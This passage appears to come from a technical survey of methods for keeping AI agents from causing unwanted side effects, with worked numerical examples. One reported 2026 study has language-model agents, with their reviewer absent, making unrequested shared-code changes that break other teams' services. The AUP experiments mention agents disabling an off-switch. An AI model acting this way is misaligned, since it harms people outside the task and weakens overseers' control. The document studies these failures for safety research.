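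The planner has to rely on the predictions. In a simpler driving test, where each splash counted separately, about five trips in 10,000 had a side effect although the limit was zero. Prediction errors may also explain why the planner found no solution for box-pushing. Srivastava and colleagues report that the eight-node controller avoided all side effects under three looser limits, and the thesis gives the slack for those tests as 15%. If that figure is right, a harmless policy existed within that slack. A likely explanation is that the learned controller gave harmless routes a small probability of harm, which was enough to break a limit of exactly zero.

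If the limit is above zero, the true rate of a side effect can exceed it, because the linear program discounts the effect by the time at which the trajectory ends. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an effect after 30 steps counts as about 0.74 of an effect, so a limit of 10% allows a true rate of about 13%.

The method also needs someone to supply the list of true-or-false facts. If the list leaves out pedestrians, the controller can't learn that splashing them is worse. Writing this list is much less work than listing every harmful history, but it still requires guessing what will matter.

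### Learning from safety labels alone

Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, removed the need for that list. Kumar also worked on the finite-state controllers, so the two projects are not independent. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, uses a trajectory's raw states and actions to estimate the probability that it belongs to each safety category, such as "mild" or "severe". The designer limits the share of trajectories in each category, which is a chance constraint on whole trajectories, without discounting.

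During training, the agent's objective includes a penalty for side effects, and the weight on that penalty rises as long as too many runs break the limit. The hard part is deciding which actions to change. A simple version makes every action in a bad run less likely, including the harmless ones. The better version traces the classifier's output back through a model of the environment to find the steps that most affected that output. This requires knowing how the environment responds to each action.

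Low and colleagues tested it on two problems with history-dependent effects:

- In a navigation problem, a dirty zone lies between the start and the goal. Spending two or three time steps in it is a mild effect, and four or more is severe.
- In a heating problem, the agent earns the most reward by keeping rooms near 21.75°C. One room contains servers and should stay below 21°C. Two or three consecutive steps above that temperature are a mild effect, and four or more are severe.

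The target was no side effects in 95% of runs. An agent trained only on the reward almost always missed it. The better version met the target almost always in the navigation problem and in most training runs of the heating problem. The simple version never met it in the navigation problem and did not reach a usable policy in the heating problem.

The classifiers were about 99% accurate, but each problem took nearly 200,000 labelled trajectories. At a minute per label, one person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to label them. Accuracy is also misleading for rare effects. If 1% of trips are harmful, a classifier that labels every trip harmless is 99% accurate. In both 2023 papers, the agents caused the harm on nearly every trip before mitigation, so the results are evidence about frequent effects.

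Both groups also compared their planners with the earlier one by Saisubramanian and colleagues, but got conflicting results for it. Srivastava and colleagues let the robot wrap the box at a cost of 5, with a total slack of 5. The older planner never wrapped the box, even with perfect knowledge of the side effects, because dividing the slack among states left only 0.05 for each. On the large grids, it caused a side effect on about 97% of box-pushing trips. Low and colleagues found that the older method had an average penalty of only 0.76 per trip. Since even a mild side effect has a penalty of 5, at most about 15% of those trips can have had a side effect. The grids differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two groups applied the slack differently. The 97% figure is therefore good evidence against the printed formula, but weaker evidence against the older method as its designers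 ran it.

### Finding the step that caused the harm

A label for a whole trajectory doesn't identify which action went wrong. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) argues that an agent considering only whole trajectories lacks the flexibility to choose individual actions that would keep it safe.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) estimates how much blame each step deserves using only the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Its model writes the probability that a run is still acceptable as a product of one factor per step. A factor near 1 means the step did little damage, and a low factor means it probably mattered. For a four-step run with factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.99, the product is 0.48, and the third step gets most of the blame.

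Taking the negative logarithm of each factor turns the product into a sum of penalties, here 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.73, which standard planners can handle. If the designer wants at least 90% of runs to be acceptable, the average penalty per run must stay below −ln 0.9, or 0.105. This condition is stricter than the original target, so it errs on the safe side for rare severe effects. For example, the method caps the penalty for a step at 7, so if 2% of runs contain one step at the cap, the average is at least 0.14 and the policy fails, even if the other 98% of runs are fine.

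The researchers tested the method on 12 simulated robot tasks in which a run was unacceptable if its total cost exceeded 25. The agent knew neither the costs nor the limit. Its average cost stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks, while a simpler method with the same information achieved this on 5. The agent used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task. With only 1,000 labels, the averages still stayed below 25, although the reward on one walking task fell by a quarter.

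However, an average below 25 doesn't show that 90% of runs were acceptable. If six runs score 10 and four score 40, the average is 22 even though four of the ten runs are unacceptable.

The method also assumes that an unacceptable run can't become acceptable again. This is true in the server room, where a later drop in temperature doesn't erase the four hot steps, but not for the driving effect that depends on the share of the route. A car that drives fast through puddles on two of its first four squares is then over the 25% limit, but if it avoids puddles for the next 16 squares, its share falls to 10% and the finished trip has no side effect.

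## Establishing what the agent can observe

A car can learn to slow down near pedestrians only if its model includes whether a pedestrian is there. A working sensor isn't enough, because the relevant data must also reach the planner. If a robot's camera films a rug but the planner receives only the robot's position, the planner has no information about the rug.

The word "observable" covers three abilities, and an agent may have one without the others:

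| Ability | Scratched wall | Dirty rug |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the trigger | The robot detects that it is slipping beside a wall | The robot registers that it is pushing the box and that the surface is a rug |
| Perceiving the effect | Its camera shows a new scratch | A sensor detects dirt on the rug |
| Recognising the effect as unwanted | It has information that the owner minds scratches | It has information that the owner minds dirt |

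When a person gives feedback, the agent may only need to perceive the trigger, because the person notices the damage and objects to it. The box-pushing robot, for example, never perceives the dirt, but it can learn from penalties to avoid a certain surface. But the agent has to perceive the trigger early enough to act on it. A car that detects a puddle only as its wheels enter the water can learn that puddles are bad, yet it detects them too late to avoid splashing people.

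An agent that has to find side effects on its own must be able to notice a change, judge that somebody would mind it, and work out which conditions led to it. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that this takes more complex general knowledge about the world. For example, an owner would mind a scratch on a wall but not a knife mark on a chopping board, though the two may look the same on camera.

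It also helps somewhat if the agent can perceive the effect but not its trigger. A vacuum cleaner that can't recognise animal faeces in its path but detects the smear behind it could stop and call its owner. This would limit the damage, though not prevent it, and early notice matters when an effect is reversible only for a short time.

### Checking the agent's state for the relevant features

A designer can test whether an agent can perceive a trigger by listing every feature the effect depends on and checking whether the agent's state contains each one. Comparing cases helps to find these features. In the driving problem, the harm changes with the car's speed, the puddles and the pedestrians nearby, so all three belong on the list.

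A feature can be missing because the agent has no sensor for it, because the state leaves it out even though the sensor works, or because the learning software doesn't use it even though the state includes it. The box-pushing robot's state includes its position, for example, but Saisubramanian and colleagues train the model that predicts penalties without it. A model that used position could memorise which squares carry a penalty in one room, but its predictions would be wrong once somebody moved the rug.

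If a model has no variable for an effect, its user can't directly tell the agent to avoid that effect, even if she foresees it. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise list this among the reasons people give planning systems incomplete goals (*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*). Even when the model has the variable, the user may not know it is there, or she may misunderstand it, for instance by guessing wrongly how small an object must be to count as "small". Both problems are more likely when software learns the variables from data than when a person chooses them.

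Learned models could also help, because a large model may include variables that its users would never have thought of. In the paper's example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the trail blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Oil isn't part of the truck's goal, but the model records which squares are oily, so a planner can predict that the animals would be stuck and have the truck clean a few squares. The researchers built this model by hand and deliberately included the oil, so the example doesn't show that a learned model would contain such a variable.

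### What happens when a feature is missing

In the technical article, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed features from the agents' states and repeated their learning experiments:

| Problem | Features used to learn the penalties | Features left after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | Whether the robot is pushing the box, type of surface | Whether the robot is pushing the box |
| Driving | Speed, puddle, pedestrian nearby | Speed |

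These omissions are realistic. A push takes one unit of time on any surface, so a designer who thinks only about the task has no reason to include the surface type. The omissions made the agents worse at learning about the side effects and avoiding them in both problems, whether they learned from human feedback or exploration.

The agents did worse because their models treated situations that differ in the real world as identical. For example, a reviewer approves of pushing the box over bare floor but objects to pushing it over the rug. The robot records both answers for the same modelled state, "pushing the box", so the feedback it receives is contradictory.

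From such feedback, the robot learns only an average penalty. Suppose it receives exact penalties, and 70% of the pushes it asks about are on bare floor (penalty 0), 20% on a surface with a mild effect (penalty 5) and 10% on one with a severe effect (penalty 10). The average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, so the robot predicts a penalty of 2 for every push. Now suppose it must choose between a 10-step route that crosses four squares of rug, each with a mild effect, and a 14-step route that avoids the rug. The actual penalties are 20 and 0, but the robot predicts 20 and 28, so it crosses the rug however much slack the user allows.

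The car makes a different mistake. It correctly learns that slow moves are harmless, because it never splashes anyone at low speed, but it can't perceive puddles and so predicts the same penalty for every fast move. Suppose one square in ten has a puddle and the average penalty for driving through one fast is 6. The car then predicts a penalty of 0.6 for each fast move. If its slack allows three slow moves on a trip of 20 squares, this prediction gives it no basis for choosing where to make them. With two puddles on the route and slow moves in random places, it prevents 0.3 splashes on average, while a car that could perceive the puddles would prevent both.

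More feedback doesn't solve the problem, because it only makes the averages more precise. An expected penalty helps the agent choose a route only if it is higher for routes with worse side effects.

Contradictory answers can be a sign that a feature is missing. If an effect is deterministic and the reviewer is consistent, all the answers for one modelled state and action should agree. When they don't, showing the reviewer the same real situation twice can help check her consistency. If she gives the same answer both times, the contradiction probably comes from a missing feature, a probabilistic effect or an effect that depends on the agent's history. Missing features can also make an effect look history-dependent when it isn't.

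In a later experiment in the article, a car whose state contained only its position also failed to learn from feedback to avoid driving fast over potholes. A person who observed ten of its trips, then tried every available change to the roads and speed limits, could eliminate the effect. This works because only the person has to know where the potholes are.

### When the agent is unsure which state it is in

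Sometimes the agent's model includes the right feature, but the agent can't be certain of its value. It then keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states, and updates it after each sensor reading. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a complaint then applies to a belief instead of a state, and that the same belief may receive conflicting complaints.

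Suppose half the squares in a room are rug and half are bare floor. The robot's sensor is right 80% of the time on both surfaces. If it reads "rug", the probability that the robot is on the rug is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If it reads "bare", the probability is 0.2. The owner objects to every push across the rug, and the robot records 10 for each objection and 0 for each approval. Out of 100 pushes after a reading of "rug", about 80 lead to an objection and 20 don't. After a reading of "bare", the numbers are reversed. What the robot learns depends on how it combines these answers:

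| Rule for combining answers | Penalty after "rug" | Penalty after "bare" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 10 | 10 | The robot treats every push as harmful |
| The majority decides | 10 | 0 | It pushes freely after "bare" and dirties the rug one time in five |
| Take the average | 8 | 2 | It prefers squares that read "bare" but still counts some risk there |

None of these rules identifies which surface is the problem, but the robot can work it out if it stores its belief with each answer. Let r be the penalty on the rug and b the penalty on bare floor. The two averages give two equations:

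0.8r + 0.2b = 8

0.2r + 0.8b = 2

The solution gives the correct values, r = 10 and b = 0. But the method needs many answers. By chance, the owner could easily object to six of ten pushes after "rug" and three of ten after "bare", and the estimates would then be r = 7 and b = 2.

It also needs at least two different beliefs. A robot with a useless sensor always has a belief of 0.5, which gives only one equation, 0.5r + 0.5b = 5. Penalties of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5 all fit this equation. The robot without a surface type in its state has the same problem, so a missing feature is the extreme case of partial observability.

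An agent can sometimes improve what it observes. If the robot takes a second reading with independent errors and again gets "rug", its belief rises from 80% to 94%. It may be worth using a step of slack to take a second reading before pushing the box over something valuable.

### Effects on what people know or believe

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to the knowledge or beliefs of agents, whether people or machines, that isn't explicitly part of the acting agent's objective. Such a side effect may leave every object where it was. During a pandemic, for example, a virtual assistant might truthfully tell Bob that the mall is open, and Bob might go there and catch an infection.

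The Bob example involves a true belief, as would revealing a surprise party. An agent can also create a false belief, by giving wrong information or by changing the world without anyone noticing. If somebody secretly eats the last piece of cake, the rest of the household still believes it is in the fridge, which is now false. Agents can also cause ignorance. A robot that clears a table by throwing everything over its shoulder no longer knows exactly where the things are.

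These effects are hard to observe because they occur in people's minds. The feature test shows that a state listing the position of every plate isn't enough to determine whether moving the plates to another cupboard causes trouble, because that depends on whether the cook saw the robot do it. The usual reward functions depend only on the state of the environment, so they don't include beliefs either.

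Klassen and colleagues propose giving the robot a share in what happens to the person who acts after it. At the robot's last step, its reward becomes

r′ = α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)].

Here r is the robot's ordinary reward, γ is the discount factor, s is the state in which the robot leaves the world, and h is the history of what the person has observed. V(h, s) is the total reward she can expect from then on, and E averages over the robot's uncertainty about what she wants and how she will act. V must depend on h as well as s because she chooses her actions based on what she has seen, while s determines their results. The weights α₁ and α₂ balance the robot's reward against hers, and were 1 and 4.01 in the experiments.

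The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen. The robot cooks a meal with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, then leaves. Next, a person comes in. She hasn't seen what the robot did and can't see into closed cupboards. The table compares three robots by how much reward she loses because of what each robot did. Each action she takes reduces her reward by 1.

| Situation | Robot with its ordinary reward | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Proposed method |
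|---|---|---|---|
| A. She needs the dishes and will look in both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B. She needs the utensils and will look in both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C. She needs the dishes but will look in only one cupboard | She can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| D. The floor is wet, and the robot's quickest path knocks over the warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E. An open cupboard shows her food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

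In A to C, the ordinary robot leaves everything in whichever cupboard is quickest for it. The second robot chooses the cupboard that would be quickest for a person who knew where everything was. A robot using the proposed method returns each item to where the person expects it, at a cost of 4. In D it walks around the sign, at a cost of 2, and in E it takes one extra step to close the cupboard.

The second robot observes the whole kitchen and its reward includes the person's interests, but it knocks over the sign because it assumes that she can see the wet floor. Recording an effect as "fully observable" is therefore misleading if the agent observes only the physical part of it.

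The experiments show that the idea can work, but under favourable conditions. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and the robot used them to calculate her expected reward. In a real kitchen, a system would have to learn how people behave, which Klassen and colleagues describe as an important challenge. Their method also doesn't penalise a false belief that doesn't reduce the person's expected reward, although many people would object to being misled. Penalising false beliefs directly would require a model of what people believe. It would also require exceptions, since telling children about the tooth fairy isn't usually considered harmful.

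### Harm to teams outside the conversation

Software agents can cause harm that they don't observe because it happens to someone else later. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this in pairs of language-model agents that work on different tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent can edit only the files it owns. If it needs a change to another file, it has to ask a reviewer, who approves only harmless changes. The researchers then make the reviewer unavailable and record whether the file's owner makes the change anyway, which they call a favour. Nobody instructs the agents to help each other, and they earn points only for their own tasks.

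The repository also contains the services of three teams that have no agent present. In a "trap" task, the obvious way to do the favour breaks one of these services, although a safe way exists. For example, one agent needs a shared function to pad codes to 10 characters instead of 8. Changing the function for everyone makes another team's codes come out wrong, but the owner can avoid this by adding an optional width that defaults to 8. The visible tests pass in both cases, so the agents can't see the damage. The researchers detect it with hidden tests and attribute it to the favour only if undoing the favour repairs the service.

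Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs, and 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. The share of harmful favours was between 25% and 75% for GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, depending on the model and the warm-up tasks. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was at most 1.4%, though Claude also did fewer favours. Since all the models worked on the same tasks, the low figure suggests that the agents could have avoided most of the harm without seeing the failed tests. They could read the shared code and choose a version that didn't affect other users. Claude may have recognised the danger, or it may tend to make narrow edits, which would protect absent teams even if it was unaware of them.

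Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm by giving the agents more information. They used only GPT-6 Luna for this, with 20 runs of 10 trap tasks in each condition:

- **Penalty:** each failed test of an absent team cost both agents 10 points, as much as they earned for passing one of their own tests. The agents also received a running record of their penalties.
- **Raw feedback:** before the next task, the agents received a list of the other teams' failed tests, with the error messages, the changed files responsible and the agent that had changed them.
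- **Causal feedback:** the agents received the same list and also the exact item in the file that had caused each failure.

The percentages below are from the paper, and the counts follow from them:

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours in 200 tasks | Harmless favours in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
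| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours but also reduced helping overall. In one case, an owner who would otherwise have made a harmless change to a log setting only endorsed it and left the work to the absent reviewer. Still, harmless favours rose from 87 to 107, so the agents mostly replaced harmful help with safer help.

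Feedback reduced harm by a similar amount, even though the agents lost no points for the damage, and they helped more often than before. However, the agents had instructions to take reported failures into account, which gave them a reason to regard the failures as unwanted. The penalty condition didn't test incentives alone either, because its running record showed how many tests had failed. The study therefore can't fully separate the benefit of perceiving the harm from the benefit of knowing that it matters. The difference between raw and causal feedback (42 harmful favours against 36) is also too small to show that the extra detail helped.

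Both kinds of feedback arrive only after the damage has happened, and only if tests detect it. A rule that limits what agents may change avoids this problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the agents to make only the changes their own tasks required, and the favours stopped. The agents no longer had to know whom a favour might harm, but an agent that needed a change to someone else's file had to wait for the reviewer to return.

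## What each mitigation method assumes about the effect

Most mitigation methods need information about the harm, and where they get it determines which effects they can handle. A rule that keeps agents out of other people's files is an exception, because it works whether or not the agents can perceive the harm. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues compares ten papers. The methods in two of them, both by Zhang and colleagues, ask a user which features the agent may change. The methods in the other eight use the designer's reward function, the options an action removes, the state in which people left a room, feedback, or a person who rearranges the surroundings.

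### Inverse reward design

A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, so the function may be wrong elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent treat the function as evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose she expresses the reward as weights w̃ on features, such as the number of steps on grass, and has a training environment M̃ in mind. The method assumes that she is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour there:

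P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here w* is the true weights, φ(ξ) counts the features along a trajectory ξ, and E averages over the trajectories that an agent with weights w̃ would follow in M̃. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*.

If the training environment contains no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect behaviour there, so the agent can't infer anything about lava from the weight the designer chose. The agent draws several candidates for w* and values each square at the lowest reward any candidate gives it.

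For example, suppose each step on dirt costs 1, and three candidates value a square of lava at −10, 0 and +10. A 10-step route crosses one square of lava, and a 14-step route avoids it:

| Value of the lava square | Total for the 10-step route | Total for the 14-step route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −19 | −14 |
| 0 | −9 | −14 |
| +10 | +1 | −14 |
| Average | −9 | −14 |
| Worst case | −19 | −14 |

An agent that plans with the average crosses the lava, while one that plans for the worst case goes around it. But the cautious agent would also avoid the unfamiliar square if it held gold worth 10, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this, in which the designer compares reward functions that the agent selects for their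 informativeness. This method did substantially better than the original in test environments.

The worst case also depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. If the starting state has zero reward under every candidate reward function, a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by assigning zero reward to the average features of a training trip.

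The agent was trained on maps with only dirt, grass and a target, then tested on maps with 5% lava. It reliably avoided the lava when its state included a separate indicator for each terrain. It did about as well with 50 raw measurements per square and no lava indicator, provided the designer's reward was a direct function of the measurements. The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was likely to label some of the lava as "target".

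The method assumes that the designer's reward is right for the training environment, a limitation that Krakovna and colleagues point out in their work on side effects. If the training room had a rug and the reward led the robot to cross it, the robot would infer that crossing rugs is acceptable. The method therefore suits effects that involve something that was absent from training. The vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair may be such a case, but only if its sensors gave different readings for hair and dust.

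### Penalising lost options

Damage often leaves the agent with fewer options, since nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used this to define a penalty that doesn't require a list of possible damage. At each step, the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s₁; s₁′),

where r is the ordinary reward, s₁ is the state after the action, and s₁′ is a *baseline state*, such as the state if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

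*Relative reachability* compares how easily the agent can reach every state y from each of the two. The reachability R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. The penalty is the average loss over all states, ignoring gains:

d_RR(s; s′) = average over y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. V_r(s) is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect from s if r were its only goal. The penalty is the average change, whether a gain or a loss:

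d_AU(s; s′) = average over r of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

A hallway with a door and a vase illustrates the two measures. It has three states: door open with the vase whole, door closed with the vase whole, and vase broken. In one step, the robot can open or close the door, or break the vase from either of the first two states. It can't repair the vase. The baseline is the open door, and the discount factor is 0.9.

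| State to reach | From "door open" | From "door closed" | From "vase broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Door closed | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Closing the door reduces the reachability of only the first state, by 0.1, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.1 / 3 = 0.03. Breaking the vase reduces the reachability of the first state by 1 and of the second by 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9 / 3 = 0.63.

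For attainable utility, we use three auxiliary reward functions, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step in a different state. The robot can stay in a state forever and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so every value is ten times the number in the table. The penalty is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 for closing the door and (10 + 9 + 1) / 3 = 6.67 for breaking the vase.

| Measure | Close the door | Break the vase |
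|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, discount 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Relative reachability, no discount | 0 | 0.67 |
| Attainable utility, discount 0.9 | 0.67 | 6.67 |

The rows use different scales, but in each the broken vase is much worse than the closed door because it makes two of the three states permanently unreachable. Without discounting, relative reachability gives no penalty for anything the agent can undo. With discounting, the penalty depends on how long the undo takes. If returning to the first state took ten steps instead of one, its reachability would fall by 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, not far from the loss of 1 for a permanent effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments, it would fall by only 0.10. The measure counts steps rather than money, so an effect that takes one expensive step to undo still gets a small penalty.

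Neither measure accounts for what people care about. Breaking a cheap mug gets the same penalty as breaking an heirloom vase if both appear in the same number of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback. Both measures also give no penalty for damage that the state leaves out, such as dirt on a rug, unless the damage affects something the state includes.

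Like any expected penalty, both measures also understate rare damage. An action with a 1% chance of breaking the vase has an expected attainable-utility penalty of 0.07, about a tenth of the penalty for closing the door. An agent could therefore prefer a small risk of permanent damage to a harmless change it can reverse in one step.

### What to compare the present state with

The baseline state can create problems of its own. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

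| Baseline | The agent compares the present state with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which it found the world | It takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt because a diner would otherwise eat it |
| Inaction | The state if it had never acted | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to be broken |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if it had skipped only its latest action | In a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so spilling coffee has no penalty |

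The sushi problem arises because eating is irreversible and the agent doesn't distinguish other people's actions from its own. Under the inaction baseline, the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step because it would have broken without the agent. Relative reachability without discounting avoids this problem because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and leaves no penalty to cancel.

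Stepwise inaction counts each action once, but it can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action, and comparing the results.

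In experiments on small grids, relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all the tested faults when they used the stepwise inaction baseline. A simpler measure, which checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed when a box blocked the way. The agent could push the box into a corner or to one side, and neither push was fully reversible. The simpler measure gave both pushes the maximum penalty, while the other two measures gave a smaller penalty to the push that left more options open.

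### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a complete method around attainable utility. Its reward function is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect from auxiliary function i if it takes action a first, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The denominator puts the penalty on a common scale, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

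The researchers tested it on five small grids. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
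| Without a model of the world | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| With the starting state as baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| With inaction as baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent without a penalty passed the last two tests because it had no reason to interfere with the vase or the pallet. Badly designed penalties cause the interference that these tests check for.

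The off-switch test shows why the method penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. The version without a model failed because it compared the action with only one step of doing nothing. The agent could still have disabled the switch after that step, so the difference looked small.

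Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses stepwise inaction and penalises gains as well as losses. The main practical difference is how many values each method has to compute. In a 15-by-15 room, a robot and a box can occupy 225 × 225 = 50,625 combinations of squares. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of these states, or about 2.6 billion values. A method that uses five auxiliary functions needs about 1.3 million if the robot has five actions.

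Five auxiliary functions were enough on the crate grid, even though the researchers generated them at random and told the agent nothing about crates. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that goals overlap, so preserving the agent's ability to pursue a few goals also preserves its ability to pursue many others, perhaps including the one the designer should have specified.

Choosing the weight λ requires care, however, because an agent with λ above 1 never finished. Reaching the goal ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the scaled penalty 1, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ.

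*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger game levels based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent preserved its ability to pursue a single randomly generated reward function. It completed its task and avoided many side effects, so the method isn't limited to tiny grids.

### Preserving future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other tasks. The simplest version also gives the agent a reason to stop a diner from eating sushi, because eaten sushi is no longer available for future tasks. The researchers therefore count a task only to the extent that the agent could also have done it after following a default policy, such as doing nothing.

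When actions have certain outcomes, this amounts to a reward of min(V(s), V(s′)) for each task, where V is how well the agent could do the task, s is the final state and s′ is the state under the default policy. In the hallway, let the tasks be to reach each of the three states. Doing nothing earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8. Closing the door earns 2.7, and breaking the vase earns 0.9. The losses are 0.1 and 1.9, exactly the totals from relative reachability before dividing by three. This follows from the identity

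max(V(s′) − V(s), 0) = V(s′) − min(V(s), V(s′)).

The method also lets the designer specify which options matter by listing tasks. A broken vase counts as a side effect if the list includes arranging flowers, but if every task is about moving boxes, it counts only when the pieces get in the way. A dirty rug rarely stops an agent from doing anything, so a designer who cares about it has to include a task that needs a clean rug.

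### Preferences inferred from the initial state

An agent that enters a room can learn something from the way people have left it. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Shah and colleagues (2019), *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, that infers people's preferences before the agent starts acting. It rests on Bayes' rule:

P(θ | s₀) ∝ P(s₀ | θ) · P(θ)

Here s₀ is the state the agent finds, and θ is a possible set of preferences. P(s₀ | θ) is the probability that a person with those preferences would have left the world in that state.

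Suppose an agent finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room. If the owner didn't care about the vase, there is an 80% chance it would have been broken by now; if the owner did care, the chance is 5%. If the agent starts out considering both attitudes equally likely, seeing the vase unbroken raises the probability that the owner cares to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%. The agent can infer this without asking the owner or seeing a demonstration.

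The absence of damage is evidence that people care about avoiding it only if avoiding it took some trouble. A vase in a closed cupboard would be whole whether or not its owner cared about it, so it provides no evidence. If an accident is rare, so that even a careless owner had only a 1% chance of breaking the vase, finding it whole hardly changes the estimate of how much the owner cares. The inference also works poorly for damage that only a robot could cause, such as water sprayed on the wall by a vacuum cleaner, because people never had to take trouble to avoid it.

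The method also requires the state to include the feature that people care about, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of such features. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to interfere with other people's actions because it uses the starting state as its baseline.

### A penalty learned from feedback

The method that Saisubramanian and colleagues developed gets its information from people's objections or from exploration in a simulator. The agent uses it to predict a penalty for every action and then chooses the policy π with the lowest expected total penalty within the slack δ:

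V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) ≤ δ

V* is the highest possible expected reward for the assigned task from the starting state s₀, and V^π is the expected reward under the new policy.

The agent's state must include what triggers the harm, and the harm must result from a single action rather than a history of actions.

The method treats every effect as permanent. If the robot dirties a rug and then cleans it, the penalty for the dirt remains and the cleaning earns nothing, so the robot has no reason to clean up.

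In simulated exploration, the agent took random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. All three strategies performed about equally well, mostly because they kept the agent near its usual route. This was enough for the tests, but if its task moved to another part of the building, the agent would have learned little about the damage it could do there.

The researchers also compared their method with an adapted version of relative reachability, which did badly however much feedback it received. It calculated the deviation using a learned model of the side effects, because the original assumptions didn't hold in these problems. With a perfect model, it did much better and sometimes matched the best possible result. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against relative reachability as Krakovna and colleagues designed it.

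### Changing the surroundings

Environment shaping changes the agent's surroundings, not its model. In the technical article, the agent plans its route and shows a person some sample trips. She estimates the damage and, if it exceeds what she tolerates, tries the change to the room with the best balance of benefit and cost. The agent then plans again. They repeat this until the damage is tolerable, no remaining change is worth its cost, or she has tried them all.

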